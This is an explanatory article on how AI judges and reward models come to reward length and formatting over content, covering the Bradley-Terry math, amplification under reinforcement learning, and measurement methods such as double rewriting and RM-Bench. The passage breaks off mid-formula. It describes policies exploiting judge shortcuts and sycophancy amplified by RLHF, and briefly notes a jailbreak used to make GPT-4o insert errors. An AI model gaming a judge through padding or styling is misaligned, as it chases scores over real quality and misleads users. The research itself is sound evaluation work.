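# Designing AI judges that score content rather than length and formatting

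## How AI judges score responses and how they learn shortcuts

An AI judge is a model that scores another model's response or picks the better of two. Judges are useful because most chatbot requests have no answer key, and human raters are slow and expensive. Judges' verdicts help train new models and determine the rankings people use to compare finished ones, so a judge's mistakes affect both.

A response's length, tone, lists, headings and Markdown (the plain-text marks that turn into bold type and bullet points) are surface features, meaning they can change while the content stays the same. A judge has learned a shortcut when it relies on a surface feature instead of the content that happened to accompany it in training. A model trained on that judge's scores then learns to produce the feature. Shortcuts have proved hard to remove. Penalizing all long responses doesn't stop a judge from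 relying on length, because its scores would still depend on it.

### Four kinds of judge

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number as a score. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually build one. They add a linear layer, called the reward head, to the end of a language model and train the whole model on preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, one that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. The score has no unit, so it means little unless compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

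An LLM judge is a language model that writes out its verdict, often after some reasoning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use one. The judge can pick the better of two answers to a question or declare a tie, grade a single answer on its own, or grade against a reference solution, which helps in mathematics. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models, so pairwise comparison becomes impractical when there are many. Single grades can miss small differences and tend to drift when the judge model changes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that what counts as "better" usually stays implicit.

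A rubric grader scores a response against a rubric, an explicit list of weighted criteria. It grades each criterion separately and combines the results. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a typical example, trains agents to write research reports. An LLM scores each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion, and the training code rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. Their weighted average is the rubric reward, which makes up half of the total reward. Separate scores for format and citations make up a fifth each, and tool use makes up the remaining tenth.

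The newest kind of judge is the typed decision model. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), it takes a text and one or more questions, each with a set of options that the caller specifies in the request, and returns a probability for every option without writing any text. When judging two responses, it might return 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Most of these models are language models trained further for this purpose. Their main attraction is price. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that the median LLM judge of 2026 cost 37 times as much per judgment as the median typed decision model and took six times as long.

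### What the verdicts are for

In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes responses, a judge scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes a current example, in which an 8-billion-parameter policy writes eight responses to each query and a larger language model scores them. The same judge model then scores the finished policy on four benchmarks. Using one judge for both is convenient but slightly worrying, because any shortcut in its scoring would raise both the training reward and the reported result.

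Best-of-N selection needs no training. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Judges also rank models against each other. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes how the company does this for long office tasks. For each comparison, it draws one LLM judge from a panel of three, and the judge picks the better of two submissions, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. The company then fits Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, to the wins and losses. Scoring presentation as its own criterion is different from letting it influence the verdict on analysis.

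### How labels become scores

The statistics behind that ranking and behind most reward models go back to one formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It says that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%. To train a reward model, developers adjust its parameters so as to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all preference pairs:

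loss = −average of ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the score contains a term w·f, where f is 1 if the response has a given feature and 0 if it does not. If both responses in a pair have the feature, or neither does, the term cancels and w doesn't change. If only one has it, w rises when the annotator chose that response and falls when they rejected it. The lower the probability the model had assigned to the annotator's choice, the larger the step. The weight settles where the predicted win rate for responses with the feature, in pairs where only one has it, matches the rate in the data.

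This procedure doesn't include the annotators' reasons for their choices. They may have liked lists for their own sake. Or they may have preferred responses that covered more ground, and the careful writers who wrote those responses also tended to use lists. Both explanations can produce the same labels on the mixed pairs, and w then receives the same updates.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, describe this in causal terms, treating length as a confounder that correlates with the qualities people want. They also point out that a reward model with this shortcut can do almost perfectly on held-out test pairs, because the same correlation is present there. Problems appear when a policy begins to write responses in which length and quality are no longer correlated.

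A small calculation shows the size of the effect. In a sample of 2,500 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined, annotators chose the structured response in 65.5% of the pairs where only one of the two was structured. Take a reward model whose one feature is structure, with weight w. On the mixed pairs its average loss is

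−0.655 · ln sigmoid(w) − 0.345 · ln sigmoid(−w)

and this is smallest where sigmoid(w) = 0.655, that is, at w = ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64.

If a judge adds that weight to its content score, a structured response beats any plain one whose content scores up to 0.64 higher. Under the model, a plain response with a content lead of 0.5 has a 62% chance of beating a rival with the same formatting. Against a structured rival, its chance drops to 46%, so the judge favors the weaker answer.

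Structure gets a weight of 0.64 when the model has no other feature to use. A reward model that could also detect the better coverage would give coverage some weight and structure less. How much less depends on how well the model can detect content, and a list is much easier to detect than a sound argument.

The pooled rate also doesn't show some of the variation between pairs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied agreement with a user's false belief, but their mathematics applies to any yes-or-no feature. They prove that if a reward model can match the annotators' preferences exactly, the average score gap between responses with and without the feature has the same sign as the average log-odds, over mixed pairs, that annotators prefer the response with the feature. A few pairs where nearly everyone rejects the feature can therefore outweigh many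 where people mildly like it.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

A bonus of 0.64 is modest when a judge compares two given responses. It matters far more when a policy can choose what to write. Reinforcement learning from a judge's score usually maximises

average r(y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where y is a response and the reference is the model as it stood before this stage of training. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. Its purpose, in the account of Shen and colleagues, is to keep the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

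This objective has an exact ideal solution, in which the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). For a structured and a plain response with equal content, training therefore multiplies the odds in favour of structure by e^(0.64/β). This is about 1.9^(1/β), where 1.9 is the annotators' odds of choosing structure (0.655 / 0.345). If the reference model uses structure half of the time, β = 1 raises that share to 65.5%, the same as the annotators' rate. With β = 0.1, the odds grow about 600-fold and the share reaches 99.8%, so the model hardly ever writes a plain response, even though annotators chose one in about a third of cases.

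Real training runs stop short of the ideal solution, and developers often rescale the rewards, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size. Still, β = 0.1 is not an extreme setting, since Shen and colleagues used 0.05.

Shapira and colleagues also show what determines how fast the change happens. Under weak optimisation, a feature's frequency shifts by roughly (1/β) · p(1 − p) · gap, where p is the feature's share under the reference model and the gap is the difference in average score. For a given gap, a policy that writes lists half of the time therefore changes fastest, while one that never writes them doesn't change at all. Their best-of-N experiment supports the predicted direction, at least for agreement with users' mistakes. Drawing more samples increased agreement on prompts where agreeing responses scored higher on average, and reduced it on the others.

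In best-of-N sampling, a judge that favors structure will pick a structured draft if the batch contains at least one and all drafts are equal in content. If a policy structures one response in five, the chance of this is 83% with 8 drafts and 97% with 16. Differences in content weaken the effect, but it still grows with N.

The KL term limits how far a policy can move towards a judge's errors but does not correct them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared scores from a trained "proxy" reward model with scores from a "gold" model standing in for true quality. At a given distance from the starting policy, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score.

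More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that true performance grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence allowed to the policy. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation doesn't help, and raising log M by a fixed amount means multiplying the data. Even this slow improvement assumes that more data can average out the errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shows in theory that independent rater errors shrink in the aggregate, whereas a shift that pushes many labels the same way passes into the reward and then into the policy. Nobody has yet measured the size of that effect in deployed systems. A shared taste for lists would be the same kind of shift, and collecting ten times as many pairs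 from the same annotators would only make the 65.5% estimate more precise.

### The discovery of length bias, 2023

The early evidence comes from models that are now several generations old, but it established the pattern. Researchers had noticed for some time that responses grew longer after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and had mostly attributed this to a quirk of the training algorithm.

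Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced longer outputs to the reward models. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human-labelled answers, average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only outputs of similar length, just 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT remained. The figure was 27% on a dataset of synthetic dialogues and 53% on one of technical questions.

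The researchers next replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. The LLM judges that made these comparisons may have favoured length, but that cannot fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight outputs from the starting model gave longer text than the length-trained policy wrote and won only 48%. The researchers suspect that the KL term pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers by ruling out repetitive filler.

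The labels themselves were only slightly biased towards length. Always picking the longer response agreed with 55.7% of them on WebGPT, 59.6% on the technical questions and 63.1% on the dialogues, which correspond to weights of 0.23, 0.39 and 0.54 by the arithmetic above. Yet WebGPT, with the weakest bias, produced the reward model whose scores followed length most closely, with a correlation of 0.72. A likely reason, according to Singhal and colleagues, is that the reward models learned little from most pairs during training, and where they did become confident, rightly or wrongly, they mostly followed length. Because length was easy to learn from these labels and content was hard, a slight imbalance could dominate the scores.

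LLM judges showed a similar leaning. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original as padding, meaning added text with no new relevant content. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 nonetheless tended to choose the longer of two creative answers by the same model, and almost always did so when the difference in word count was large. The paper cautions that the longer answers may really have been better, a concern that doesn't apply to the padding test. The preference has also changed over time. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the LLM judges of 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalize it.

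## When length and formatting are a shortcut and when they are part of quality

Some LLM judges reward padding and others penalize it. Calling either tendency a bias assumes a standard for how length should affect a score. The people who build and test judges have used several different standards, often without saying which.

### What makes a feature spurious

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, offer an exact definition. Write down a list of features that a response can have, say its length, its number of headings, its correctness and how much relevant ground it covers, and fix a collection of prompts and responses. A feature on the list is spurious if average true quality doesn't depend on it once you hold the prompt and the other features constant. For length:

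average quality given (prompt, other features, length) = average quality given (prompt, other features)

This has to hold for practically every prompt in the collection. Lists fail the test in any collection that includes recipes, because numbered steps help a cook, even though they do nothing for a letter of condolence. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a similar example with conciseness. A summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so no single bonus or penalty for conciseness suits both.

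The answer also depends on which other features are on the list. If coverage is missing, length will usually count as relevant, because longer responses tend to cover more and length is the best remaining sign of coverage. If coverage is added, length may become spurious. The collection must also contain responses that differ in length but match on everything else. Otherwise there is nothing to compare, and any feature would count as spurious. This requirement constrains tests of formatting, because a five-word response can't have ten headings.

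Whether length is relevant also depends on what quality includes. If the reader's time counts, padding lowers quality even when the facts stay the same, so length is relevant but counts against an answer. Lamparth and colleagues regard length as partly informative because it directly makes an answer more comprehensive but also goes along with hedging and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their definition classes every feature as either relevant or irrelevant, so it tends to count such mixed features as relevant.

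### Four targets for an unbiased judge

The crudest target is zero correlation between scores and lengths across a collection of responses. It is easy to measure but may be the wrong target. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a fix for length bias, acknowledges in its limitations section that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the true correlation may not be zero.

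Suppose each extra 100 words in a collection of responses adds, on average, one point's worth of useful content. An accurate judge's scores will then rise with length. A designer can remove the correlation by subtracting one point per 100 words, but then a response that spends 200 extra words on material worth 1.5 points scores half a point lower than it would have without them. Lamparth and colleagues classify this as overcorrection through a misspecified target. It differs from penalizing a spurious feature too heavily, because even a smaller length penalty would penalize something that matters.

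A second possible target is equal scores for equal content. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies a version of this to school mathematics. Length should make no difference to the score when correctness is the same, so that wordiness alone never puts a wrong answer ahead. The paper explicitly does not aim for neutrality about length in general. For its test, a language model rewrote correct answers to be longer, averaging 477 words. An older reward model built on the small language model DeBERTa scored the longer versions higher, while some state-of-the-art reward models scored them lower.

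Designers can also aim for a judge that picks the longer response as often as human readers do on the same pairs. Or they can aim for one that favors responses that meet the length the prompt asks for. Response-conditioned training for reward models has this second purpose.

These targets lead to different judgments on ordinary cases. In the table below, the zero-correlation column assumes the designer reaches that target by penalizing length and lists. The human column is a guess at what most readers would choose.

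| Pair of responses | Zero correlation | Equal content, equal score | Human lean | Instructed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer, with and without padding | Unpadded | Tie | Probably unpadded | No verdict |
| A complete answer and a truncated copy | Depends on the penalty | Complete | Complete | No verdict |
| A recipe as numbered steps and as one paragraph | Paragraph | Tie | Probably the steps | No verdict |
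| The same facts in 50 and in 200 words, when the prompt asks for 50 | 50 words | Tie | Probably 50 words | 50 words |
| A short answer and a longer one that covers more | Depends on the penalty | Longer | Usually the longer | No verdict |

Requiring zero correlation between a judge's scores and response length is the worst standard. In a collection made only of complete answers and their truncated copies, the longer response is always better, so a perfect judge would fail. The standard gives the right result in the 50-word case by luck, and would give the wrong one if the prompt had asked for 200 words. Truncated copies are also a weak test on their own, since a judge that only counted words would pass, so *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses padded copies as well.

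Giving equal scores for equal content is closest to the definition of a spurious feature, but it results in ties for three of the five pairs, and most readers probably wouldn't consider them ties. Presentation matters in each of those pairs. Padding wastes the reader's time, numbered steps are easier to follow while cooking, and a request for 50 words makes length part of the task. A workable version would need to account for these differences with a small penalty for wasted words and a separate check on explicit instructions.

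### Desirability and information mass

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) investigate what judges respond to in longer answers. They assume that the quality a judge perceives is the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the response. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and is independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, and it grows with length. They measure it as conditional entropy, roughly how much the response contains that the prompt doesn't already determine.

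In the main experiments, GPT-4 answered the 805 requests in AlpacaEval, a standard set of chatbot requests, under various extra instructions. GPT-4 also judged each answer against the one it gave without extra instructions, so that ordinary answer has a win rate of 50% by definition.

One set of experiments changed desirability while keeping entropy about the same. Pasting three copies of an answer together tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate with GPT-4 as the judge fell below 50%. Answers that were illogical, contradictory, toxic, one-sided or full of trivia did much worse than ordinary ones. So GPT-4 was not judging by length alone. A weaker judge, Llama 3 8B, gave the pasted copies a much higher win rate, which suggests that it was closer to doing so.

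A second set changed the amount of information. Concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons and detailed ones 65.8%. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write answers within fixed ranges of length and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Average words | Entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 363.6 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 414.4 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 434.8 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 447.5 | 71.2% |
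| 913 | 456.3 | 67.0% |

Entropy keeps rising with length, but the win rate drops in the longest range. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency. They may well be right, but they never measure desirability directly, so it could be used to explain any result that information mass doesn't. The experiments are better evidence for the direction of both effects than for the claim that the two together make up quality.

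Twenty-five people with expertise in language models compared the same kinds of answers, choosing the concise ones in 10.8% of cases and the detailed ones in 61.6%. Detailed answers therefore did 50.8 points better than concise ones with people and 49.9 points better with GPT-4. When Llama 3 70B wrote the answers, the gap was 40.5 points with people and 39.7 with GPT-4, and with Qwen1.5 72B it was 36.3 and 29.5. By the human-lean target, GPT-4 did not overrate detail here, although its scores rose with length.

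Correcting the scores towards zero correlation with length made them agree less with human judgments. The length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to remove the part of the result that length predicts, was 35.2% for GPT-4's concise answers, more than three times the win rate from human judgments.

Hu and colleagues scored concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten common reward models, and all ten ranked detailed answers first and concise ones last. The people in their study ranked the answers in the same order, so the ranking alone can't show whether the models were responding to length, as Hu and colleagues concluded, or to the extra information.

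A judge that favors informative answers could reject every padded answer and still choose a detailed false one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that compare answers to questions about images. They were right more than 65% of the time on a benchmark where the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

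### How far judges lean beyond human readers

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison with human readers on a larger scale, using 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Annotators picked the better response or declared a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve LLM judges did the same, with each pair presented in both orders. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

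On average, the judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. Compared with an even split, people favoured the longer response by 10.2 points and judges by 14.9, so human readers share roughly two-thirds of the judges' preference for length. Ten of the twelve judges exceeded the human rate, including GPT-4o-mini by 11.3 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.8. GPT-5 was 3.7 points above people overall but 4.4 below them in English.

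The excess depends on how much the lengths differ. For overall quality, judges and people differed by 0.2 points when the lengths were within 25% of each other. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did. As Mikhailov and colleagues point out, length and content vary together in these pairs, so the gap could partly come from judges and people valuing the added content differently.

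Pairs that annotators rated as ties come closer to holding content fixed. When a judge preferred one response in these pairs, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time, whereas a judge unaffected by length would be near 50%. The figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. It was 68.5% for safety, though there is no clear reason why the longer of two harmless answers would be less harmful. This is probably the benchmark's best evidence that length, or something closely related to it, sways these judges without good reason. It isn't conclusive, because a single annotator labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it, and a tie can hide a slight difference that a judge detects.

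Ties also distort the headline comparison. The human shares are adjusted for ties, apparently by counting each one as half a win for each side, which pulls the shares towards 50%. On safety, annotators declared a tie in 94.6% of cases, and their share for the longer response was 51.0%. Judges declare far fewer ties, so the same preference for longer responses moves their shares further from 50%. The comparison is fairer on overall quality, which had only 13.8% ties. There, judges chose the longer response in 71.0% of cases, against 67.8% for people.

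The human lean is also a problematic target because people don't agree on it. When judging overall quality, annotators favoured the longer response in 86.7% of Hindi pairs and 58.4% of Spanish pairs. The subsets differ in annotators, sample size and response length, so Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing such gaps to language alone. Still, a judge fitted to the Hindi labels would look badly biased when measured against the Spanish ones.

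### Why preference labels can't settle the question

It might seem that enough human labels would reveal how much people value length for its own sake. Usually they can't, and a small example shows why. Let c be 1 if a response covers its topic fully and 0 if it doesn't, and let l be 1 if it is long and 0 if it is short. Suppose that in the training data every full response is long and every partial one is short, and that annotators choose the full, long response 73% of the time. A reward of the form a·c + b·l then fits the labels whenever a + b = 1. All of these fit equally well:

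- a = 1 and b = 0, where people value coverage and ignore length
- a = 0 and b = 1, where they value only length
- a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, where they value coverage and dislike length

A padded response that covers little (c = 0, l = 1) would score 0, 1 or −0.5 respectively. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out general conditions under which preference labels can be interpreted causally. The recorded label must be the one the person would give to the pair they saw. No unobserved factor may influence both which pairs a person sees and which responses they prefer. Every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of appearing. No dataset contains every possible text, so they relax this last condition to cover every combination of the underlying features. Even this weaker condition is hard to meet for length, because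 responses that are both complete and succinct are rare.

Rare combinations do less damage than absent ones, but they still lower accuracy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on data in which they set the correlation between two features, truthfulness and instruction-following. The preference labels came from a fixed formula with weights of ¼ and ¾. As they raised the correlation from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on similar test pairs, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on test pairs where the correlation was negative. At a training correlation of 0.6, close to the dataset's natural 0.63, accuracy on the negatively correlated pairs was 59.7%. More data would eventually fix this, but it could take a lot, since in ordinary regression a correlation of 0.9 between two features multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by about five.

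Who writes the prompts can also affect whether a reward model favours long answers. Medical experts tend to ask specialised questions, get long technical answers and like them. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favour long answers to medical questions, even when a layperson with the same question would prefer a short one. In an experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness as the two aims, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tied each annotator's aim completely to the type of prompt. All three of their reward models then reached just under 55% accuracy on pairs that did not follow this pattern, little better than guessing.

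Even when all combinations occur, a model that measures content poorly will credit some of it to length. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which a hidden factor drives both content and length, and preference equals twice the content plus noise. Length has no effect on preference at all, yet a regression on length and an estimate of content gives length a weight of about 0.53. The shared cause can't produce this by itself, because with a perfect measure of content the weight would be zero. If content and length each have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the estimate of content has error variance s², the weight is

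2ρs² / (1 + s² − ρ²)

For example, with ρ = 0.6 and s² = 0.5, this comes to 0.53. The paper's correction removes the part of both preference and estimated content that length predicts, which brings the weight to about zero. That is correct in the simulation because length was made irrelevant there. If people really did value length, the same procedure would remove that preference too.

An intervention can separate the explanations. Someone changes one feature on purpose and asks people to choose again. In the example with coverage and length, this requires only one new kind of pair, with equal coverage and different lengths. The coverage term cancels, so the labels estimate b directly. If annotators choose the longer version half the time, b is 0. If they choose it 40% of the time, b is ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.41, and a must be 1.41. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for collecting preference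 data with this kind of deliberate control over the features. They consider it ideal to assign prompts and responses at random to a representative group of people.

An edit rarely changes length alone. Cutting a response can remove a needed qualification, and padding it can bury the main point. The edited pairs also need new human labels, which cost money. A designer can save that money by labeling them all ties, but the judge then learns the designer's own target from labels that aren't evidence of what people value.

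## Measuring how far a judge relies on surface features

It is easier to find out what a judge responds to than what people value, because a researcher can have the judge score as many edited responses as the budget allows. The easiest measures use only ordinary responses and their scores, but they reveal the least about what affects the judge's scores.

### Correlation between score and length

A common starting point is the correlation between a judge's scores and the lengths of the responses. A researcher can compute it over all responses at once, which gives the pooled correlation, or separately for each prompt. These can have opposite signs, as in this invented example:

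| Prompt | Words in three responses | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A question with a one-line answer | 50, 100, 150 | 3, 2, 1 |
| A request for an essay | 450, 500, 550 | 7, 6, 5 |

The reward model gives the shortest response to each prompt the highest score, and the correlation between length and score within each prompt is −1. Pooled over all six responses, the correlation is +0.83, because the essays are longer and also score higher than the short answers. The signs can also be reversed. If, from shortest to longest, the short answers score 5, 6 and 7 and the essays score 1, 2 and 3, the judge gives the longest response to each prompt the highest score, but the pooled correlation is −0.83.

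The pooled figure is misleading because it includes the general level of scores for each prompt, which is unrelated to the judge's preferences. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so training does not determine that level. Adding 4 to every score for the essay request would change neither the loss nor the winner in best-of-N sampling.

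The correlation within prompts avoids this problem, but it still can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for the useful content that longer answers often contain.

### Rewriting a response twice

For lists, tone and other yes-or-no features, a similar measure that is easy to compute is the average score of responses with the feature minus the average score of those without it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why this measure fails. If the negative reviews in a collection also contain more typos, the difference in scores includes the effect of the typos and can be large even for a reward model that ignores sentiment.

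A better test uses counterfactual pairs, meaning two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. Language models can write these cheaply. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. But the rewriting model also makes unrequested changes. For instance, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos.

Their remedy is to rewrite every response twice and compare the two rewrites with each other, leaving the original out. For length it works like this:

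- A long original becomes a short version, which the model then lengthens again. The effect of length is the score of the re-lengthened version minus the score of the short one.
- A short original becomes a long version, which the model then shortens again. The effect is the score of the long version minus the score of the re-shortened one.

The average score difference between the two versions, taken over all responses, estimates how much the feature itself changes the score. Corrected typos don't affect this estimate because both versions have been through the rewriting model.

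To check the method, the researchers chose a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again. The result began "It was great", had no typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Across the collection, estimates from a single rewrite moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while those from double rewriting stayed close to it.

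Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction and add to the score without interacting with the feature. Typo correction meets the first condition. Length is harder, because a model has to remove content to shorten a response and add content to lengthen it. The researchers tested length using a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and found an effect near zero, as they expected. That is an easy case, though, because a missing fact would hardly change a sentiment score.

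For several leading reward models of 2024, the plain comparison of averages gave much larger length effects than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of the plain comparison. That may be true of the reward models they tested, but it can't explain why two LLM judges from 2023 preferred the longer versions when Zheng and colleagues deliberately padded answers.

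### Skew and miscalibration

An effect on the score does not show whether people would have made the same choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore put pairs made by double rewriting before human annotators as well as judges. For pair i, let Δs be the judge's score for the version with more of the feature minus its score for the other version. Let J be 1 if Δs is positive and 0 otherwise, and let H be 1 if the majority of annotators preferred the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs:

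skew rate = (1/N) · Σ J

miscalibration rate = (1/N) · Σ |J − H|

A judge's skew rate should match the annotators' own rate, which needn't be 50%, so a higher skew rate doesn't always mean a worse bias. The tested judges preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%. But people preferred the structured versions about as often as the reward models did, and the reward models were less miscalibrated on structure than on any of the other four features. The LLM judges departed most from human choices on length and vagueness.

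A judge can prefer the wordier version as often as annotators do and still disagree with them on many pairs. If each prefers the wordier version in 60% of pairs, but their choices are unrelated, they will disagree on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of pairs.

Miscalibration also has a weakness, because its formula counts a tie declared by annotators as a vote against the version with more of the feature. If annotators saw no difference in any pair, a judge that picked at random would have a miscalibration rate of 50%, even though its choices did no harm.

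The rewrites can also change the content. In the sample pair for length, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one also mentions jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol levels. Because this is new information, a judge that prefers the long answer may be responding to content rather than length.

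### RM-Bench and the gap between easy and hard

Counterfactual pairs hold content roughly equal, so they don't show how often a judge's preference for a style leads to a wrong verdict. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests this by pairing right and wrong answers in different styles. In its opening example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding an empty closing clause to the false version raised it to 4.66, a change nineteen times as large as the one caused by the error.

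The benchmark has 1,327 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, both right and wrong, so the judge can't find the right one by recognizing the stronger model. For chat, the researchers used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert factual errors. For mathematics and code, they sampled repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect solution.

Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. In chat, the correct responses average 40, 351 and 423 tokens (pieces of words) respectively. Crossing the styles gives nine comparisons per prompt:

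| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right, detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

In easy comparisons, the right answer has the richer style. In hard ones, the wrong answer does, and in normal ones, the styles match. A judge that chose answers only by richness of style would score 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. A judge that considered only content would score the same on all three. The gap between easy and hard accuracy therefore measures how much a judge's verdicts depend on style. Reports of the gap should include normal accuracy, because a judge that guesses at random also has no gap.

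These are four of the 2024 results, in percent, with the gap in points:

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 | 56.2 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | −11.9 |

Skywork had the highest average of the judges tested, but it did worse than chance when the wrong answer had the richer style. BTRM and SOLAR, in the last two rows, differ by only 0.1 points on average, yet BTRM strongly favors rich styles and SOLAR leans towards plain ones. SOLAR's negative gap means that it also depends on style, although a reader who looked only at hard accuracy would think it was the best judge in the table.

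The gap matters for training because a policy drifts towards the style the judge rewards, in both right and wrong answers. If the policy occasionally writes a correct answer plainly, a judge like BTRM will usually prefer a wrong one with headings. Liu and colleagues found some support for this link. Across four reward models trained on different preference data, those with higher hard accuracy in chat produced policies whose results depended less on style. But the sample is small, and the correlation between benchmark scores and policies' results on other tasks was moderate (0.55, p = 0.07). There is also a proof that tests of this kind cannot guarantee that a judge has been fixed, which is covered in the discussion of training against corrected judges.

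Even the normal comparisons don't match length exactly. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351, so a judge biased toward longer answers is at a slight disadvantage there too.

### Corrections to rankings

When a judge's verdicts serve only to rank models, researchers can correct the ranking without changing the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. It estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

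To estimate this, they fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = sigmoid(strength + φ · tanh(d / s) + difficulty)

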